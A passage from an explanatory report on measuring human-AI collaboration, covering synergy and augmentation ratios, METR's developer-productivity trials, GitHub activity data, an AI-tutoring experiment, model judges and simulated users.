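Campero and colleagues divide the pair's score by the better of the two individual scores. This ratio is 78/80, or about 0.98, for the radiologist, 1.31 for the question-answering experiment and 0.47 for the food experiment. It is above 1 exactly when synergy is positive, but the two measures can differ on how large the synergy is.

Ratios can be used to compare tasks scored in different units, as long as zero on each scale means none of the thing measured. Length meets this condition, but Fahrenheit temperature doesn't, so 100°F is not twice as hot as 50°F. Ratios of percentages can also hide large reductions in errors. Going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of errors but gives a ratio of only 1.01. Campero and colleagues therefore also convert percentages to odds, the share right divided by the share wrong, which raises that ratio to 2.02. The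 conversion moves every ratio further from 1, and the radiologist's ratio falls to 0.89. It makes sense where the last few errors matter, as in preventing plane crashes, but elsewhere it exaggerates improvements that have little practical value.

Of 79 measurements collected from 25 papers, 38% had a ratio above 1. The same study surveyed 49 researchers, mostly authors of those papers, whose median guess for this share was 50%. The 38% figure is rough because it weights large and small studies equally and includes several results from some papers. Taking only the best result from each paper raises the share to 56%. Hemmer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider literature, where AI usually improves people's performance but the pair seldom outperforms the AI alone.

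### Skill alone and skill with AI

Averages do not show whether the people who do best alone are also the ones who do best with AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate the two skills separately, using a statistical model from educational testing. For person i and question j:

- working alone, Pr(correct) = f(θᵢ − βⱼ)
- working with AI, Pr(correct) = f(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ)

θ is the person's skill alone, κ is their skill with AI, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when people have the AI. This γ is unrelated to the reliance level above. The function f converts the result into a probability. Because the model accounts for difficulty, getting easier questions does not make someone look more skilled.

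Riedl and Weidmann fitted this two-skill model to the answers of 667 people and found that it predicted unseen answers better than a model with one skill per person. The correlation between the two skills was 0.34, so many people changed rank when they got the AI. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64. That estimate is probably more trustworthy, because three questions are too few to measure anyone's ability well. The method supports conclusions about the group, but an employer cannot use it to identify which applicants work well with AI.

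It also suggests that skill with AI might consist of awareness of what the model knows or needs to know. People whose messages showed more of this awareness did better with the model, but not clearly better without it. Language models scored the awareness from the messages, so the scores may partly reflect how well people write prompts.

Riedl and Weidmann report "synergy" of 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 with GPT-4o. These are gains over people working alone, which this report calls augmentation. They also compare the human-AI pairs with the models alone, and find that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o's 71%. Chang and colleagues, using the same experiment, found people with GPT-4o less accurate than the model alone on most questions.

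Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o 32 points ahead of Llama when both models worked alone, while Chang and colleagues put it 25 points ahead, probably because the two papers scored the models differently. If the test of the AI alone imposes limits that real use does not, such as requiring single-letter answers, the human-AI pair has a lower score to beat, and researchers may find synergy that would disappear in a fairer test.

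### The score and what collaboration contributed

A human-AI pair may score well simply because it has a strong model or a lot of time. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) distinguishes a system's achievement from attribution, the part due to how people and AI work together. Achievement covers the quality of the result, the computing cost, and the effort and experience of the people involved. To find attribution, researchers compare different ways of organising the work while keeping the model, task and resources as similar as possible.

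When a research system gains an AI critic that looks for flaws, any improvement in the research might come from the criticism or merely from the extra computing. The version without a critic should therefore get the same computing budget as the system and critic combined.

In the X-ray example, the score of 78 is part of the system's achievement. The synergy of −2 means that this score is 2 points below the AI alone, but it does not show what to change. Suppose the hospital also tried a screen that displayed the AI's confidence, and similar radiologists with the same model and the same amount of time scored 83. The design would have added 5 points. Designers can use this kind of comparison to find a better way of working even when neither version beats the AI alone, so it is often more useful to them than synergy. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested their framework, called 9A, on real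 research projects.

### When synergy is the wrong standard

If the law requires a radiologist to sign every report, the hospital cannot use the AI alone. It can only decide whether to give her the AI, so the relevant figure is the augmentation of +18. Synergy would be a bad target because a radiologist who approved every AI answer without reading it would score 80 and raise synergy from −2 to 0, while defeating the purpose of the law. The hospital should look at how many of the AI's mistakes she corrects and how many of its right answers she overturns. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, request further checks and overrule the AI. Otherwise she may take the blame for results she could not control.

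Synergy is also nearly impossible when the AI alone is far better than the person. If the AI had read 98 of the 100 X-rays correctly, a perfect partner could add only 2 points. Guo and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain little from seeing the participants' answers as well as the AI's. A negative result in such an experiment is weak evidence about the interface. It may be a reason to stop having a person check every case, at least where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. But accuracy counts all errors equally. If the AI's 2 mistakes were missed broken necks and the reviewer's were missed hairline cracks in a toe, the pair could be safer than the AI alone despite a lower score.

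Some tasks have no AI-alone arm. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a chatbot could advise beginners but could not do the physical work. If its score alone is counted as zero, synergy equals augmentation, and a claim of synergy means only that people did better with the AI than without it. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots did test the models alone, but they started from a complete written case, which real patients do not have. Their higher scores therefore do not show that patients should leave the work to the AI.

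The pair can also be slightly less accurate than the human alone but much faster. Suppose a translator working alone gets 90 of 100 documents right and an AI gets 60. Together they get 88 right, and the translator spends 15 minutes on each document instead of an hour. Synergy in accuracy is −2, but this figure leaves out the 75 hours the translator saves. The arrangement is worthwhile if saving 37.5 hours for each extra error outweighs the harm that error does, which may be true for hotel brochures but is unlikely to be true for drug labels.

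Researchers can combine quality and other aims in a single score, but the result then depends partly on how they weight each aim. Li and Nakahara simulated an analyst designing charts with an AI and found that the pair scored higher than either one alone in 34.7% of the settings they tried. When they gave more weight to readability and scale, the share rose to 67%. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how often real analysts benefit.

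### The arms in Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses. The physicians and the AI each started with a short case summary and had to ask for further details and tests. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

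MAI-DxO far outperformed the physicians tested on simulated cases, but the reported figures cover only AI alone and physicians alone. They include no arm in which physicians used MAI-DxO, so they measure neither its augmentation nor its synergy. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

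How much a physician could add to the AI depends on which cases each gets right, and the two accuracy figures don't show that. If both figures apply to the same cases, a combination that always chose the correct answer when either had it could score anywhere from 83%, if the physicians were right only where the AI was, to 100%, if they were right on every case it missed. Researchers would need case-by-case results, like those in the table of X-rays, to narrow that range.

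박 cites a criticism from TechCrunch that the participants were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would give such cases to specialists or a team. A comparison with specialists might have produced a smaller gap.

Microsoft has also announced a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. If some physicians use the system and comparable physicians do not, the study could measure augmentation. To measure synergy as well, the researchers would have to record the system's own diagnosis for each patient before the physician decides.

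## Which outcomes are measured, and over what time

The translator who made two more errors with an AI but saved 75 hours did slightly worse on accuracy and much better on speed. Both measures are valid, so researchers have to decide which outcomes matter for the task and how long to follow them.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

The international standard on usability is a useful starting point. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which particular users can achieve particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Ma and colleagues apply the three goals to human-AI systems:

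- Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve what they set out to do, without harmful consequences.
- Efficiency concerns the resources this takes, such as time and mental effort.
- Satisfaction covers comfort and the positive attitudes and emotions that come from using the system.

The standard defines usability as an outcome of use, not a property of the product. A writing assistant that suits lawyers drafting contracts may be useless to schoolchildren, so a good result for one group does not show that the software is usable for everyone.

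Twelve professional journalists tried AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles, and a rival tool in sessions of up to an hour. The study measured effectiveness by the number of angles worth pursuing, efficiency by mental demand, and satisfaction by how helpful the journalists found the tool.

These goals can conflict. If the tool listed fifty angles instead of five, journalists might find more worth pursuing but tire of reading the list. If it chose one angle for them, they would save effort but might not trust the choice. Ma and colleagues mention that fully automated decisions can likewise be efficient but seem less trustworthy. ISO counts both time and human effort as part of efficiency, and these can conflict too, because an assistant can make a job slower but easier.

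### What people believe and what the clock shows

Asking people to rate a tool is easy, and many evaluations do only that. Ma and colleagues found that, of 25 papers that quantified a system's effects in use, eight reported only users' ratings. Ratings are a sensible way to measure how satisfied people feel, but they are a much less trustworthy measure of time saved.

The best-known evidence for this is a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the tasks took an average of two hours each.

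The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
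|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them faster. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues adjusted their estimate because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

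The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged the difference AI made. This is hard to judge from experience, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

Developers also reported the measured times themselves, by logging how long they spent on each task. But recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Screen recordings provided a check on many of the logs, and other ways of measuring the outcome showed a similar slowdown.

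Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. If so, a developer might reasonably keep using the tool for the effort it saved, even though it took more time.

The slowdown was also measured in an unusual setting. The developers knew the projects very well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both familiarity and project size contributed to the slowdown, and they say the result is compatible with large gains on small, new projects.

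### The follow-up experiment

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, and by more than these estimates.

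The figures are probably too low because the experiment lost the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that an AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people.

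Measuring time had also become harder, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked on a task and then struggled to say how long the task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study. One option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have even more reason to stay out of the study.

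METR (2026) also published a survey in May, in which respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in 2025. Together, the experiment and the survey make a speed-up likely but leave its size very uncertain.

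### Code written and software released

The survey respondents distinguished between working faster and producing more of value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar difference in records of developers' activity. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

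| Outcome | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Measured in lines of code, the same developers' activity rose seventeenfold. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and deciding what to publish, which limits how much software is released however fast the AI writes. They also found that the number of new apps had grown in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

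The 180% increase in commits and the 30% increase in releases are not exactly comparable. The figure for releases includes only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, which most had not. These developers may well be more active than average, and AI increased commits less among active developers. The 30% also covers only the combined effects of autocomplete and interactive agents, because the study has no separate estimate for autonomous agents. But nearly the same developers contributed to the figures for commits and for projects, so the drop from 180% to 50% is harder to attribute to differences in who was measured.

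In the 2025 METR trial, when developers were allowed to use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish. Researchers who counted lines would have concluded that AI made these developers more productive. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Developers therefore could not appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

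### What logs can stand for

Commits and lines of code are examples of log data, which software collects automatically as people work. Logs of a human-AI system can also contain the number of turns in a conversation, the suggestions a person accepted, and the edits and corrections they made. Researchers call these process measures because they describe how the work went. Collecting them costs little, does not interrupt anyone, and does not depend on memory.

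The counts are accurate but often hard to interpret. Twenty turns with a chatbot could be a productive discussion or a long struggle to be understood. A user who corrects nothing may have received excellent answers or may not have read them. In the METR trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which could mean that the output was unreliable or that they asked for several versions and kept the best. Most of the developers also said they had to make major changes to clean up the AI's code, and the interviews and surveys made it clearer that the low acceptance rate reflected unreliable output.

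Logs are therefore most useful for explaining a result measured in some other way. Becker and colleagues labelled 84 hours of screen recordings and found that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. These differences may help explain the slowdown, but they don't prove what caused it.

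Li and Nakahara proposed five measures for cases where an analyst designs charts with an AI. Software can calculate the first four from logs. The first two are synergy and appropriate reliance. The third is the number of interventions, such as rejecting a chart or replacing a variable, that the analyst needs to reach a good result. The fourth is whether the AI needs less correction in later sessions, so measuring it takes more than one session. The fifth covers the analyst's sense of control, trust and workload, and requires a questionnaire.

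Li and Nakahara have tested the four log measures only on their simulated analyst, in 4,980 sessions. When the AI kept the analyst's earlier judgements, the number of interventions needed to reach a target fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When it did not keep them, the number rose from 1.95 to 2.47. The measures thus detected differences that the researchers had built in. Real analysts get tired, learn and fixate on their first idea, and it is not known whether the measures provide useful information about them.

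The simulation suggests two problems to expect with real people. First, the AI's tidy layouts made charts seem better than they were, so the analyst sometimes stopped too early. In such cases, a low number of interventions would be a bad sign. Second, the logs are not quite enough by themselves, because judging a chart requires knowing which variables matter. Li and Nakahara used statistical analysis to work out a substitute answer in advance, but in a real factory there may be no agreed answer to score against.

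### Seconds, hours and months

Ma and colleagues divide evaluations into three time scales. Immediate evaluations, such as a record of clicks, cover seconds or less. Short-term ones, such as the sessions with AngleKindling, last minutes or hours. Long-term ones last days or more. This last category is broad, since it includes both a three-day trial of one system and a six-month public deployment of another. The review includes no other studies of a system in everyday use.

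Short studies are vulnerable to the novelty effect, a change in behaviour caused by a tool being new that fades as people get used to it. The GitHub data contain a similar pattern. In the first week after developers adopted autonomous agents, the agents' commits equalled 554% of the developers' earlier output. The average was 85% over the first ten weeks and 34% over weeks 21 to 30, so a ten-week study would have reported more than double the later effect. Novelty is probably not the only cause, because people often adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, also had a first-week jump of 413%.

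The effect of interactive agents followed a different pattern, falling from 115% in the first ten weeks to 90% in the next ten, then rising to 109%. Demirer and colleagues think the rise came mainly from better models rather than from practice with the tool. Among early users of Claude Code, one of these agents, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same during the study, showed no such rise. Long studies of AI have to allow for changes in the product, and should at least record which model people had at each point.

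People also change which tasks they take on. Some developers told METR that they now did different kinds of tasks that suited AI agents. Timing only the tasks they used to do would miss the value of the new ones.

Drop-out can also bias the results of long studies, in either direction. If frustrated users leave a six-month trial of a chatbot, those who remain will seem more satisfied than the original group was. In METR's second experiment, people enthusiastic about AI stayed away, so AI looked less helpful than it probably was. Researchers need to find out who left and why, because they can't tell the direction of the bias from the number of drop-outs alone.

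*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools results from many studies, found that the effect of generative AI on learning did not differ significantly with the length of the intervention. This is weak evidence that time makes no difference, because real differences can fail to reach statistical significance. It may matter more whether students still have the AI when they take the test.

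### Practice with AI and an exam without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested students both with and without AI in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025). The experiment involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students solved practice problems, then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

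The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for the practice period. The control group had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. These scores out of 100 are based on results in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

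| | Practice, with any AI provided | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, but their exam results were not significantly different from the control group's. If the researchers had measured only practice, both chatbots would have looked very successful. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

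The chat logs help explain the result. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers repeatedly asked it that, it was right only 51% of the time. Students with GPT Base did not do significantly worse on exam problems when it had made more logical errors on the matching practice problem, though there was weak evidence of harm from its arithmetic errors. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems, rather than that they learned wrong methods from it. GPT Tutor had the right solutions and withheld them, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of those two safeguards.

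Students took the exam at the end of the same session, so it measured only short-term learning from one lesson. To find out whether regular chatbot use weakens their maths over a school year, researchers would have to test them again months later without the chatbot.

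## Who takes part and who runs the study

The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less with GPT Base, and a teacher who only rated the chatbot's replies might have missed it too. Papers often call both kinds of judgment "human evaluation", and the term can cover people in quite different roles. Participants use the system; raters judge its output, often without using it; and affected people experience the consequences, whether or not they took part in the study.

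### Student, teacher and parent

In a study of an AI tutor, the student is the participant, a teacher who reads the conversations afterwards is a rater, and a parent is affected by the result. Suppose the tutor solves a homework problem as soon as the student asks. The student may rate it highly because it saved time, while the teacher may mark it down because the student did none of the reasoning. The parent may be pleased with the homework mark but disappointed by the exam mark months later. All three can be right, so a study has to state whose judgment it reports. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which teachers evaluated a tutoring system meant for students. They suggest that parents or administrators could also have evaluated it, but warn that groups with different priorities may use different standards.

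The field tests in the pilot of NIST's ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) programme produced a disagreement of this kind. NIST calculated separate risk scores from users' questionnaires and annotators' labels, with higher scores being worse.

| Application | Annotators' score | Users' score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV application | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 3.56 | 2.03 |

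Users rated the TV application lower than the annotators did, and the other two applications higher. In their questionnaires, users said the TV application gave away no spoilers, but they rated it only middling for being helpful, complete and satisfying. The annotators answered different questions, including whether the application had broken its rules, so the scores do not show which group judged better. Averaging the two groups' scores can hide these differences.

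### Whom to recruit

| | Cost | Skill | Motivation | Resemblance to real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Varies; can be hard to find | Whatever real users have | Often have their own reason to do the task | Closest |
| Domain experts | High | Know the subject, perhaps not the AI | Professional interest, little time | Close only if the system is for experts |
| Students | Low for universities | Similar to one another | Grades, course credit or pay | Close for a tutor, poor for most workplaces |
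| Paid crowdworkers | Low | Mixed and often unknown | Pay, so some may hurry | Depends on the task |

Participants' pay gives a rough idea of how costs differ. The developers in METR's first trial earned $150 an hour, while the journalists who tried AngleKindling received $30 for up to an hour. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers $20 an hour to talk with AI tutors and writing assistants for *SimulatorArena*. Kulveit and colleagues think researchers could lower costs by sharing platforms and outsourcing recruitment, as clinical trials do.

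Sixty-six adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, used the AI tutors. Dou and colleagues chose fairly hard problems to interest adults, and let participants pick their own because people given random problems tend to have shallow conversations. These are sensible ways to motivate paid participants, but schoolchildren don't get to pick their homework problems, so the results may not carry over to schools.

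People within one group also differ a great deal. In 34 cases, two crowdworkers happened to take the same problem to the same AI tutor. In 35% of these pairs, only one person reached the right answer. With a handful of participants, researchers can easily mistake such differences for a difference between tutors.

In these papers, "expert" can mean either a physician who tests software for clinical decisions or a crowdworker who has passed a qualification test. Ma and colleagues distinguish the two, and add that even domain experts, whose judgements tend to be more reliable, may not see a system as its users do. A paper that reports expert ratings of medical advice should state the experts' qualifications, because they may be screened crowdworkers who have never treated a patient.

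Researchers also need to record participants' skill at using AI, because experts in a subject may lack it. A physician with 20 years' experience may be trying a chatbot for the first time. Riedl and Weidmann found that how well people worked alone only partly predicted how well they worked with AI. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked participants how familiar they were with AI and how often they used it, and adjusted for both when comparing groups. Such answers are easy to collect, though people may misjudge their own skill.

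### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that rates outputs in place of a human rater. A researcher gives it the criteria, the scale, and a conversation or document, and asks for a score. Unlike older automatic scoring, this does not require a correct answer to compare with, so a model can judge a letter or a tutoring session. It can also rescore everything overnight when the researcher changes the system.

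The usual way to check a model judge is to have it and people rate the same sample. Dou and colleagues tried five models as judges, using the same 1-to-10 criteria as the participants. They chose GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 to 0.89, and it showed no sign of favouring its own answers. Those correlations are between averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one tutor's sessions on problems of one difficulty. Averaging removes much of the disagreement over single conversations, so the result supports using this judge to compare tutors but gives much less reason to trust its grade for one student's session.

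A high correlation can also hide inflated scores. A judge that added two points to every tutor's rating would still rank the tutors correctly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared people's ratings of a customer-service agent they had used with GPT-5.1's ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed (by 55% of the length of the scale) and on overall quality (by 18%), but slightly lower on its success at the task.

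People know best how a conversation felt, but their ratings are not always the right standard for whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark in that study automatically checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check. Some of them were probably mistaken, since a customer cannot see the database and may not know whether a refund went through. In other cases the check may have been wrong, because it can reject a valid alternative solution, and auditors have found errors in the benchmark's tasks.

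Ma and colleagues also warn that model judges may be biased toward text from certain models. The order in which a judge sees two conversations can affect which one it picks, so Dou and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

### How simulated users work

To create a simulated user, a researcher gives a language model a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and perhaps a description of the person it should imitate. The model then exchanges messages with the system under test until it is satisfied, gives up or reaches a limit. Dou and colleagues write the message at turn t as

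yₜ ~ π(· | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

where π is the model, I is what the user knows and wants, S is how they write, and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The symbol ~ means that the model draws its message from a range of possible ones, so two runs can differ. The system under test does not receive I. If it did, it could often finish the task without asking the user anything.

A model that simulates a user from only a goal and some background tends to write like an assistant. In the tutoring task, these simulated students averaged about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave the model a profile of a real participant, based on more than 25 traits such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification. The average message fell to 24 words. The correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and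 from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulated users still struggled to make grammar mistakes or avoid formal mathematical notation, and longer profiles made them worse at keeping to a person's conversational habits.

GPT-4o extracted each profile from that participant's own conversation, so the simulated users imitated people the researchers had already studied. Someone testing a tutor for a new group of pupils would first need conversations with pupils from that group, or would have to assume that the old profiles still fit.

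### People and simulated users on the same tasks

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that how closely a simulated user has to resemble a person depends on its purpose. Researchers can compare simulated users with people by the wording of their messages, their mix of requests and complaints, or how often the system succeeds with them. Two studies from 2026 made such comparisons on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but both research teams replaced it with people who followed written instructions.

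| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 in most of nine groups, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, mostly English speakers in the US |
| Tasks | 18, all retail | 165, airline and retail |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | About 50%, by choice of tasks | Up to 77.8% |

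Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested 31 models as customers, and the agent looked better with most of the general-purpose ones than with human customers. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. Four models trained to imitate people or play roles had lower success rates than people, which the researchers attributed to trouble following the instructions. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

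In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the averages are close, but they are misleading. The researchers had run the agent five times on each task with a simulated customer, then chosen three tasks at each success rate: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. To compare these rates with people's, they calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate on tasks at level i and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants the error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. Errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average. Some of the first difference may be luck, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task that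 it sometimes completes.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent itself succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second, a difference that testing with a single simulated customer could not have revealed.

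Simulated customers can also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer had usually misunderstood or left something out. A developer who saw only the simulations might work on the agent's mistakes and neglect its handling of confused customers.

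The people in both studies were also playing a role. Someone who had really lost a parcel might be less patient than a volunteer, so these comparisons may understate how much simulated customers differ from real ones.

### Checking the checks

A simulated user can pass the usual tests and still be unsuitable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. They then tried evaluation methods from four earlier studies. Two methods detected six of the faults each, one detected five, and the behavioural index from Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking.

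One simulated user failed without any planted fault. The real user had chosen alternate history as the topic of a YouTube channel, but the simulated version chose internet mysteries and then requested a name, logo and banner to match. Two of the earlier methods gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the real user's goal.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, but the team had designed both the faults and the measures. A fault also counted as detected if any one measure fell reliably, however slightly. The measures were much worse at sorting individual conversations. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the faulty conversations, the best measure kept only 10% of the sound ones.

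The researchers then compared six simulated users with real people in 351 sessions spent making things such as apps and games. A profile-based simulated user running on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like real people than SimulatorArena's did, both across the whole group and in individual sessions. But SimulatorArena's ranking of nine agents was closer to the order implied by real users' reactions, with an agreement of 0.67 against 0.44, where 1 is the same order. The most lifelike simulated user may therefore not be the best one for choosing between products. This conclusion is tentative because the same model judge labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, and its mistakes could have made the rankings agree.

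### What simulated users are good for

Simulation is useful mainly because it is cheap and repeatable. Dou and colleagues used it to compare 18 AI tutors on 50 problems each. At their average of $0.09 per conversation, those 900 conversations would cost about $80, compared with about $4,800 using people. Every tutor also met the same simulated students, which is hard to arrange with people. A developer can test and reject a new design within hours.

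Simulation can also expose flaws in a study before anyone recruits participants. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published experiment into a program that presents information and questions to simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they knew, and reviewed a total of 98 places where the tool had flagged missing, unclear or conflicting information. All 12 finished. They saw uses for the tool in planning studies but stressed that simulated answers are not evidence about people. The review did not test whether studies planned this way turn out better.

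Simulated users cannot replace people in studies of how a system affects people. A simulated student can carry on a plausible conversation with a tutor, but giving it an exam afterwards would not show what a child had learned. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Researchers should report whether the products rank the same with people as with simulated users. This requires far less testing with people than repeating the whole comparison, and it checks the simulation on the products it helped to choose.

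### Who runs and pays for evaluations

Whoever runs a study decides whom to recruit, what to compare and, often, whether to publish the results. University researchers are usually free to publish, but they mostly use the same products as the public and have to find their own participants. Developers can test unreleased models, change the interface and study records of millions of conversations, but they also profit from good results. In its diagnosis study, Microsoft tested its own system and chose which doctors to compare it with. Such choices affect how good a product looks, even when researchers make them in good faith.

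SimulatorArena used simulated users and a GPT-4o judge to rank AI models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first. Most of the study's researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They checked whether the judge scored its own answers too highly, which is a good response to such a conflict of interest, but the check could not cover GPT-5 because none of the human participants had used it.

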